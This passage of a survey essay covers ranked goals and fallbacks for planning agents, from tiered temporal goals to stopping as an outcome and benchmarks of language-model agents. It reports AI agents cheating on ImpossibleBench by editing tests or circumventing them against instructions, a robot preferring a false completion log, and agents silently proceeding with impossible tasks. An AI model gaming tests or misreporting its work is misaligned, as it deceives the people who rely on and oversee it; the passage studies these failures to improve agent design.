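| Clean Lab II, then Office D | tier 3 | no tier, because the robot is locked in |
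| Go through the offices to D, clean it, then clean Lab II if the gate is open | tier 2 | tier 1 |

Suppose the agent tries the tiers from highest to lowest and accepts only a plan that guarantees the tier. It finds no plan for tier 3 or tier 2, since both depend on the manager. For tier 1 it may choose the first or the third strategy, because both guarantee a clean Office D. If it chooses the first, it stops next to an open gate with Lab II still dirty. If the agent accepts any plan that might succeed, it heads straight for Lab II and may never clean Office D. These two ways of accepting plans apply the earlier cautious and optimistic rules to whole strategies.

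De Giacomo and colleagues define an adaptive strategy that chooses the third row. At any moment, a tier is enforceable if the robot has a strategy that achieves it whatever the manager does, and pending if the robot can achieve it only with the manager's cooperation. After every event, an adaptive strategy applies these rules:

- If some tiers are enforceable, it guarantees the highest of them. Among the ways of doing so, it chooses one that keeps open the highest tier that it can keep open without giving up the guarantee.
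- If no tier is enforceable, it acts so that the highest pending tier remains possible.

At the start, tier 1 is enforceable and the others are pending. To keep tier 3 open, the robot would have to enter the lab first and risk being unable to clean Office D, so it gives up tier 3 and keeps tier 2 open. After cleaning Office D, it checks the gate. If the gate is open, tier 2 becomes enforceable and the robot must achieve it.

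Optimising for a single tier would not produce this behaviour. A robot that optimises only for tier 1 can stop after cleaning Office D, and one that optimises only for tier 2 can go to the lab first.

The example also shows that a temporal formula can easily fail to express what its author meant. De Giacomo and colleagues write tier 3 as "eventually Lab II is clean, and from the next step on, eventually Office D is clean". This works if "clean" is true only at the moment of cleaning. But if a room stays clean after the robot cleans it, the robot can clean Office D first, then Lab II, and wait one step. Office D is still clean at that step, so the formula is true even though the order was wrong.

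### Computing an adaptive strategy

The method treats the task as a game between the robot and its environment. It does most of its work before the robot starts:

1. For each tier, it translates the formula into an automaton and combines this with the description of the building. It then finds all the states from which the robot can force success, and all the states from which success is possible if the environment cooperates.
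2. For each pair of tiers, it finds the states from which the robot can guarantee the lower tier while keeping the higher one possible.
3. While the robot is running, it looks up the current state in these results, identifies the highest enforceable tier and the highest tier it can keep open, and takes the action stored for that pair.

Step 2 starts with the set of states in which the robot has achieved both tiers and works backwards. It adds a state to the set if the robot has an action there that meets two conditions. At least one response by the environment must lead to a state already in the set, and every other response must lead either to the set or to a state where only the higher tier is lost. It repeats this until it can add no more. Walking to Office D meets both conditions for tiers 1 and 2. Entering the lab first does not, because the manager could respond in a way that loses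 tier 1.

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an adaptive strategy always exists and that their method finds one. Extra tiers add relatively little computation. Three tiers require three single analyses and three paired ones, and ten tiers require ten and 45, so the work grows with the square of the number of tiers. The building and the formulas can add far more. The number of states doubles with every independent fact about the building, and the size of an automaton can grow doubly exponentially with the length of its formula. Both problems arise even with a single goal, though the researchers note that the worst case for formulas is rare in practice. They report no experiments with the new method, so its speed on realistic problems is unknown.

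Any ranking that sorts courses of events into finitely many levels can be written as a multi-tier goal, because the sets "level 2 or better", "level 1 or better" and "level 0" are nested, as the tiers must be. For example, if an owner most wants parts A and B but would accept C and D as substitutes, tier 1 is "A and B, or C and D" and tier 2 is "A and B".

An adaptive strategy doesn't use probabilities, so the cleaning robot gives up tier 3 even if the manager closes the gates on only one day in a thousand. Once the robot has guaranteed what it can, it also keeps the highest possible tier open, even when this makes a middle tier much less likely. Suppose the robot has secured tier 1 and can continue in two ways. The first gives a 90% chance of tier 2, and the second gives a 1% chance of tier 3 and otherwise only tier 1. An adaptive strategy has to take the second.

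### Policies that nothing beats

Tiers also require every pair of outcomes to be comparable. A preference automaton drops this requirement. It consists of a machine that tracks events, as before, and a partial order on its states. To compare two courses of events, we compare the states they end in. For the delivery robot, the states could be the four possible deliveries, ordered by set inclusion, so that A alone and B alone are incomparable.

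Probine, Kulkarni and Topcu (2025), in *Privacy-preserving Nash Equilibrium Synthesis with Partially Ordered Temporal Objectives*, use such automata for two agents that take turns acting and keep their preferences secret from each other. They look for a pair of strategies from which neither agent can get an outcome it strictly prefers by switching alone. Such a pair may not exist, even though an agent has no reason to switch to an outcome that is incomparable with the one it has. One small game has no such pair because each agent prefers that the other end the game, and either can always arrange this by changing its strategy.

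In that setting, each pair of strategies leads to one outcome. If chance plays a part, the agent has to compare the probabilities of several outcomes, even though some of those outcomes are incomparable. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu studied this problem in *Probabilistic planning with partially ordered preferences over temporal goals* (2023). It requires defining when one policy, a rule that picks an action for every situation the agent may meet, is better than another.

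A ranking without incomparable outcomes allows a simple test, which compares the chances of reaching each level or better. For a partial order, we can use sets of outcomes in place of levels. Call a set upward-closed if, whenever it contains an outcome, it also contains everything better. A policy is better than another if it is at least as likely to end in every upward-closed set and more likely to end in at least one. Suppose the delivery robot has three policies:

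| | North route | South route | Old route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| A only | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| B only | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Neither part | 20% | 20% | 35% |

Apart from the set of all outcomes, which every policy reaches with certainty, there are four sets to check:

| Upward-closed set | North route | South route | Old route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 20% | 20% | 10% |
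| At least A | 70% | 30% | 55% |
| At least B | 30% | 70% | 20% |
| At least one part | 80% | 80% | 65% |

The north route is better than the old route in every row, so the robot should never take the old one. The north and south routes are each better in one row, so neither is better than the other. No policy is better than either of them, but that doesn't make either one at least as good as the other.

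The number of upward-closed sets can grow exponentially with the number of incomparable outcomes. Checking only the sets that consist of a single outcome and everything better takes less computation, but it can rank policies incorrectly because it leaves out "at least one part". For example, one policy might always deliver exactly one part, with even chances of A and B, while another delivers both parts half the time and nothing otherwise. Each has a 50% chance of delivering at least A and a 50% chance of delivering at least B, but only the second ever delivers both. The second therefore ranks higher under the smaller check. Under the full test the two are incomparable, because the first always delivers at least one part and the second leaves the owner with nothing half the time.

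To find a policy that no other policy beats, a planner can give each set a positive weight and maximise the weighted sum of the probabilities. No policy can beat the result, because a policy that did would have a higher sum. But choosing weights also settles comparisons that the owner left open. The robot takes the north route if "at least A" has a higher weight than "at least B", and the south route if it has a lower one. Asking the owner is safer. If she says she would rather have A alone than B alone, "at least B" is no longer an upward-closed set, because it contains B alone but not the better outcome, A alone. The north route then wins or ties on every remaining set, so the robot can take it without using weights.

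## When stopping is better than the next-best result

A planner that works down a ranking accepts the first outcome it can reach, however bad. Suppose part B is not on its shelf, and the only other one in the building is inside a machine someone is using. The delivery robot could take it out of the machine and deliver both parts by 5 PM. If the robot's owner ranked only the four combinations of parts, this plan reaches level 0, so the robot will prefer it to delivering A alone. She would much rather the robot left the machine alone and told her B was missing, but her ranking doesn't cover the machine or the message.

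### Stopping as an outcome

When a robot stops and reports, it leaves things as they are and the owner knows that the job is unfinished. She can rank that world like any other:

| Level | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | Both parts arrive, and neither comes from a machine in use. |
| 1 | Part A arrives alone, and the robot reports that B is missing. |
| 2 | The robot delivers nothing and reports why. |
| 3 | Both parts arrive, but B comes from the machine in use. |
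| 4 | The robot delivers nothing and records the job as done. |

If an agent can always stop, and its actions have predictable effects, it will never bring about an outcome that it ranks below stopping. A ranking has no zero point of its own, but stopping gives the agent a practical cutoff, because only the outcomes ranked above it are worth acting for. The chains of Governatori and colleagues have a similar cutoff, since each ends with the least that a person finds acceptable.

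The false record at level 4 can follow from two reasonable preferences, even if the robot isn't malicious. Suppose the owner says that ideally the parts arrive and the log shows they arrived, as two separate preferences. If the parts can't arrive, an honest log breaks both preferences, while a false one breaks only the first. Counting broken preferences and comparing them by set inclusion therefore both rank the false log higher. System Z ties the two, which leaves the robot free to lie. The owner can correct this by adding that if the parts don't arrive, ideally the log shows they didn't. System Z gives this third preference rank 1, so an honest failure stays at level 1 and a false log drops to level 2.

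How stopping ranks also depends on when the agent stops. If a robot replacing a boiler stops before removing the old one, the house stays warm. Once the old boiler is out, stopping leaves the house cold, and installing a poor substitute may be better. Before any step it cannot undo, an agent should therefore check what would happen if it had to stop right afterwards.

### Rules that outrank the task

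An owner may want some outcomes to rank below stopping, regardless of the task. She can give a rule strict priority over the task by making it a strict preference, but two independent rules cannot both be strict preferences.

Lexicographic priority avoids the conflict by ranking the rules, as Bonet and Geffner did with goals. The agent considers a rule only when two outcomes tie on all the more important ones, so only the top rule is a strict preference over all worlds. The task is one entry in the ranking, and the designer decides which rules go above it.

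Grandi, Lorini and colleagues explain why the order is necessary in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022). Suppose a robot has two rules, not to kill humans and not to leave the door open, and can keep only one of them. Counting broken rules gives a tie, and set inclusion doesn't favour either choice. If the designer ranks the rule against killing first, the robot gets the obvious answer, which is to leave the door open.

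Their main example is a hospital robot that is delivering blood when it finds someone standing in its way. Its two plans are to ask the person to move, which causes a delay, and to sound a loud air horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. The robot has a rule never to do anything dangerous and a less important rule never to annoy anyone. Its task has two parts, which are to reach its destination and to do so without delay.

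| Plan | Avoids danger | Avoids annoyance | Arrives | Arrives without delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then move | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Sound the horn away from the theatre, then move | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sound the horn near the theatre, then move | no | no | yes | yes |

A number from 1 to 3 sets where the delivery ranks among the robot's priorities. Grandi and colleagues call this number the robot's degree of morality and suggest lowering it from 3 to 2 for an urgent delivery, such as blood for an operation in progress.

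| Setting | Order of priorities | Away from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | danger, annoyance, delivery | ask | ask |
| 2 | danger, delivery, annoyance | horn | ask |
| 1 | delivery, danger, annoyance | horn | horn |

At setting 3, the robot asks because the horn would annoy people, and avoiding annoyance matters more than being on time. At setting 2, punctuality matters more, so the robot uses the horn, except near the theatre, where the rule against danger still comes first. Setting 1 would put the delivery ahead of safety, so Grandi and colleagues recommend restricting this robot to settings 2 and 3.

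In their model, asking always works, so the robot never has a reason to stop. But suppose the person has headphones on and doesn't move. The robot is already late, and it can now either sound the horn or give up and report. The listed facts have twelve combinations: danger or none, annoyance or none, and a delivery that is on time, late or never made. Ranking all twelve, with 0 as the best level, puts the remaining options at these levels:

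| Setting | Stop | Horn away from the theatre | Horn near the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

At setting 3 the robot stops wherever it is. At setting 2 it stops only near the theatre, and at setting 1 it never stops. Changing the urgency moves the cutoff, even though the facts and the robot's abilities stay the same.

The example also shows that stopping is not always safe. In the model, an outcome is dangerous only if the robot sounds its horn near the theatre. A patient could die if the blood never arrives, but none of the listed facts describes the patient. If the designer adds a rule that no patient may come to harm for lack of blood, stopping may break that rule, while sounding the horn breaks the rule against danger. An agent can obey any number of prohibitions on its own actions by stopping in time, but stopping doesn't guarantee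 that it will satisfy rules about what happens to other people.

Lexicographic priority makes choices easy to explain, because when two plans differ on the list, the agent can point to the rule or set of rules that decided between them. Comparing two given plans is also quick, but finding out whether any plan satisfies every rule is much harder. Grandi and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning.

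### A trivial breach against a large benefit

A drawback of strict priority is that the smallest breach of a higher rule outweighs any benefit lower down. At setting 3, the hospital robot would deliver blood late to a hundred patients to avoid annoying one visitor. Lowering the setting to 2 fixes this case, but the rule against danger still outranks everything else, and "dangerous" could mean anything from a startled nurse to a surgeon's slip. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is less suited to values that an agent can satisfy to varying degrees.

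Uncertainty makes the drawback worse. Suppose the robot's first priority is to minimise the chance of injuring someone. Driving down a corridor carries a tiny risk and staying in its dock carries none, so the robot will never leave the dock. If the rule instead forbids only actions certain to injure someone, it will almost never apply.

One reply is to set a threshold, so that a risk below one in a million does not count as a breach. The robot can then do its work, but if two nearly identical risks fall on either side of the threshold, one counts as a breach and the other does not. Small risks also add up. Over 10,000 errands, each with a risk just under the threshold, the chance of at least one injury is about 1%. A threshold for the year's total risk would prevent this, but the risk allowed on one errand would then depend on all the others.

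Another reply is to divide the rule by severity. The designer can rank "nobody suffers a serious injury" above the delivery and "nobody gets a bruise" below it. Someone has to draw a boundary for each division, and cases close to a boundary will look arbitrary, as they did with the cups of coffee. But the designer doesn't need numbers, and the urgency setting already treats annoyance this way.

If the penalty for a breach is large but finite, a large enough benefit can outweigh it. If the penalty for one breach equals the value of 1,000 deliveries, the robot will accept a breach to make 1,001. It will also accept a breach when it overestimates the benefit, which is a reason to keep strict priority for some rules. Suppose an owner forbids a programming agent to edit the tests that check its work. The agent may judge that an edit is trivial and the benefit of finishing is large, but the owner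 made the rule because she does not trust the agent to make that judgement.

Strict priority therefore works well for a few prohibitions whose breaches are clear-cut, provided the agent can obey all of them by stopping. Matters of degree fit it poorly and belong lower in the order or in a weighted scheme.

### Impossible tasks for language-model agents

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. In a language-model agent, the model's output controls actions such as clicking a button or running a program, and the results go back to the model as new input. These agents' behaviour comes from their training and instructions, not from a built-in ranking of possible worlds. Experiments on them can therefore show whether they choose as a sensible ranking would recommend, but not whether an agent with such a ranking would do better.

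*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests what agents do when they can see that a task is impossible. In one case, the agent has to sort a list of incidents by a column called "Company eye", which does not exist. The researchers ran agents on tasks like this, picked out the step at which the problem became visible, and saved everything the agent had seen up to then. They gave this record to other models and examined only the next action. The available actions included messaging the user and reporting that the task was infeasible.

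A separate model, o4-mini, scored each response. It gave the top score for recognising and reporting the problem, a middle score for hesitating or searching further, and zero for carrying on as if the task were possible. The share of responses to impossible tasks that received zero ranged from 35% to 65% across the 13 models in the results, and was 59% for GPT-4o, 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 41% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the other responses hesitated or searched further without clearly reporting the problem. If the middle score was half the top score, as the published averages suggest, GPT-4o reported the problem in about 8% of cases and hesitated or searched further in about 33%.

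The failures included harmful substitutes and false assumptions. One agent selected the "Company" column instead of "Company eye" when sorting a list. Sorting by company might have been a reasonable fallback if the agent had told the user, but without a message she can't know that the list isn't the one she asked for. Another agent had to order six laptops with a setting that the order form did not offer, and it started to place the order without it.

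The researchers selected moments that were likely to cause trouble, so these rates don't measure how often agents fail in everyday use. The judge was also imperfect, matching human scores in about 76% of a sample of 160 cases. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

### Giving an agent a way to stop

Agents that write software face a similar temptation when they cannot pass the tests honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered existing programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written description. In one task, the agent must write a function that counts certain numbers. The correct count for one input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The instructions gave priority to the description, so an agent could pass only by cheating, and the researchers used the pass rate to measure how often agents cheated.

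GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time on 349 tasks from real software projects, each with an added test that contradicted an existing one. It cheated 76% of the time when the researchers instead changed a single expected result in each task. Some agents edited the tests despite an explicit instruction not to, while others left the tests alone and wrote code to get around them. For one task, GPT-5 created a value that counted as equal to any text, so that two contradictory tests would both pass.

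On a set of shorter problems, the wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models cheated. The researchers tried four versions, all of which prohibited editing the tests. The loosest told the agent to follow the description and pass all the tests. Another included a partial ranking: "A correct implementation is more important than passing flawed tests." The strictest told the agent to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, rather than tailor its code to pass. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of these problems under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest. For o3, an earlier OpenAI model, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The strictest version differs from the loosest in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which phrase made the difference.

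On the larger software tasks, the strict wording helped much less. It reduced cheating from 66% to 54% for GPT-5 and from 55% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.1. This may be because the agents had no proper way to obey the instruction to stop. The system returned each failed submission with feedback and required them to continue for a fixed number of turns. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the run at once by submitting a phrase that asked for human intervention. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell only slightly.

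This experiment is the closest to the argument about stopping, because the researchers made stopping an outcome that the agent could reach. For GPT-5, adding this option made a much larger difference on these tasks than strict wording did. But ending a run early also leaves less time for cheating, and the results do not distinguish this effect from a real preference for stopping. For Claude Opus 4.1, making the option available was clearly not enough.

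### When the user would accept a substitute

In *ImpossibleBench*, the right response is always to stop. *HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun et al., 2026) studies the opposite case, in which the agent should find a substitute. Its agents search a database of 3,971 social services in Indiana for a user who needs help with, for example, food or a utility bill. Another language model plays the user. In half of the 240 conversations, a service matches the user's first request. In the other half, nothing matches, but the user would accept an alternative, such as a different time, and mentions it only if the agent asks whether she can be flexible.

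All seven models chose the right services less often when they had to find an alternative:

| Model | First request can be met | Alternative needed | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 55.8% | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.2% | 45.8% | 23.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 69.2% | 45.0% | 24.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 82.5% | 52.5% | 30.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.8% | 30.0% | 30.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 78.3% | 35.8% | 42.5 |
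| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 85.0% | 38.3% | 46.7 |

To succeed, the agent must notice that the search found nothing, ask about the requirement that rules everything out, change only that requirement and search again. In ranking terms, it has to find the best world in which the user does not get her first choice. According to Li and colleagues, many agents gave up when a search found nothing, relaxed too many requirements at once, or forgot requirements that the user had already stated. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did best when the first request could be met, but its performance dropped the most when it could not. It also had the shortest conversations, which suggests that it often recommended something before asking enough questions.

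The user in these conversations has a ranking of alternatives, and the agent must discover it. Giving the agent the ranking in advance would remove the need to ask, but the benchmark does not test this. Some of the drop may also come from the eight-turn limit, since a conversation about alternatives takes longer.

### Broken tools and calls for help

Agents also have to change their plans when a tool stops working. *Hell or High Water* (2025) found that agents could not reliably find a backup plan, even after receiving an explicit message that a function was unavailable and that they should try another.

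*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage such failures do. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The researchers took the mix of faults from problem reports on 1,774 public software projects, so most were permanent and most produced an explicit error message. They ran two open models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, in three agent frameworks, for 1,350 runs with and without faults. Faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept no greater share of its score than the smaller one.

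More than 90% of the runs with faults still ended normally, so agents usually delivered something, but of much lower quality. The low scores don't measure how many agents chose badly, because an agent that honestly reports a broken tool also leaves its task unfinished and may have made the best choice available. The researchers separately counted runs that gave a plausible answer without evidence from the tools. They found 27 in the 450 runs with faults (6%) and 21 in the 450 runs with the same equipment in place but no faults, so the faults were not the main cause.

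Even a successful recovery can be worse than stopping. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Detour Is the Danger* that an agent that works around a failure can drop a safeguard from the original plan.

Agents can also hand the problem to a person. In *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 twelve healthcare tasks, such as registering patients in an emergency department. They simulated each task five times with each model, for 120 runs in total. Each run had three stages, light, medium and heavy, and each stage added new difficulties with the technology, the patient and the workplace. At every stage, the model wrote a plan of action.

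At the light stage, 10 of the 120 plans involved human help, and none depended on a person to complete the main task. At the medium stage, 111 involved human help and 54 depended on it. At the heavy stage, all 120 involved human help and 88 depended on it. The number of plans that changed, postponed or replaced the original task rose from 5 at the light stage to 115 at the heavy stage.

The order of these responses looks sensible, since the models first tried to solve the problem themselves, then asked for support, and finally left the core of the task to a person. But Bai and colleagues recorded only whether each response occurred, not whether it was appropriate, and the models wrote plans without carrying them out. A ranking should also include the burden that a call for help puts on other people. At the heavy stage, 102 of the 120 plans asked for an urgent response, which would strain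 a ward with too few staff.

### Agents with an explicit order of fallbacks

A few recent systems give agents an explicit order of fallbacks, though mostly for methods rather than outcomes. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) describes a router that assigns a weight of 1 to each preferred tool and 2 to each backup. For a refund, it uses one payment service and confirms by email. If either fails, the router gives the failed tool an infinite weight and calculates the remaining route with the lowest total weight, perhaps with another payment service or a text message. If no route remains, the router calls a language model to choose a lesser goal or refer the problem to a person.

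In 19 test scenarios, the router never failed silently, while a fixed workflow with prepared backups did so three times. In one of these, email and text messages both failed, and the workflow issued the refund and finished without telling the customer or reporting a problem. Bholani used simulated tools and a scripted stand-in for the language model, so the tests show that the routing logic works as designed, but not how a real model would choose a lesser goal.

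*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) tested a ranking of planning methods with real models. Each agent ranked its methods for a task, tried the first, and moved on to the second and third if the task remained unsolved. Success rose substantially, but trying one strong method repeatedly produced much of the same gain. Any test of ranked fallbacks therefore has to account for the extra attempts they give an agent.

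The nearest study to a ranking of outcomes is Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*. It covers tasks such as scheduling meetings and choosing apartments, and defines the right response by what the agent knows about the user's preferences:

- If one acceptable action suits every preference the user might have, the agent should take it.
- If every possibility is feasible but no single action suits them all, the agent should ask.
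- If the request is infeasible, the agent should propose the permitted change to its requirements that has the lowest cost.

The costs order the permitted changes, much as a ranking orders fallbacks. Models that correctly decided to propose a change did not always propose a usable one. Spelling out what a response had to contain substantially increased the number of fully correct responses. This gain came from clearer instructions, so it does not show what difference a ranking would make to an agent that otherwise had none.

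No published experiment appears to compare language-model agents given an explicit ranking of outcomes, including stopping, with the same agents given no ranking. Such an experiment would need to allow both groups the same number of attempts and include some tasks where stopping is best and others where a substitute is best. Existing benchmarks tend to reward only stopping or only substituting. An agent that always stopped would have a perfect record on *ImpossibleBench* and fail every *HoosierHelp* conversation, so neither result alone can show whether an agent ranks stopping correctly.
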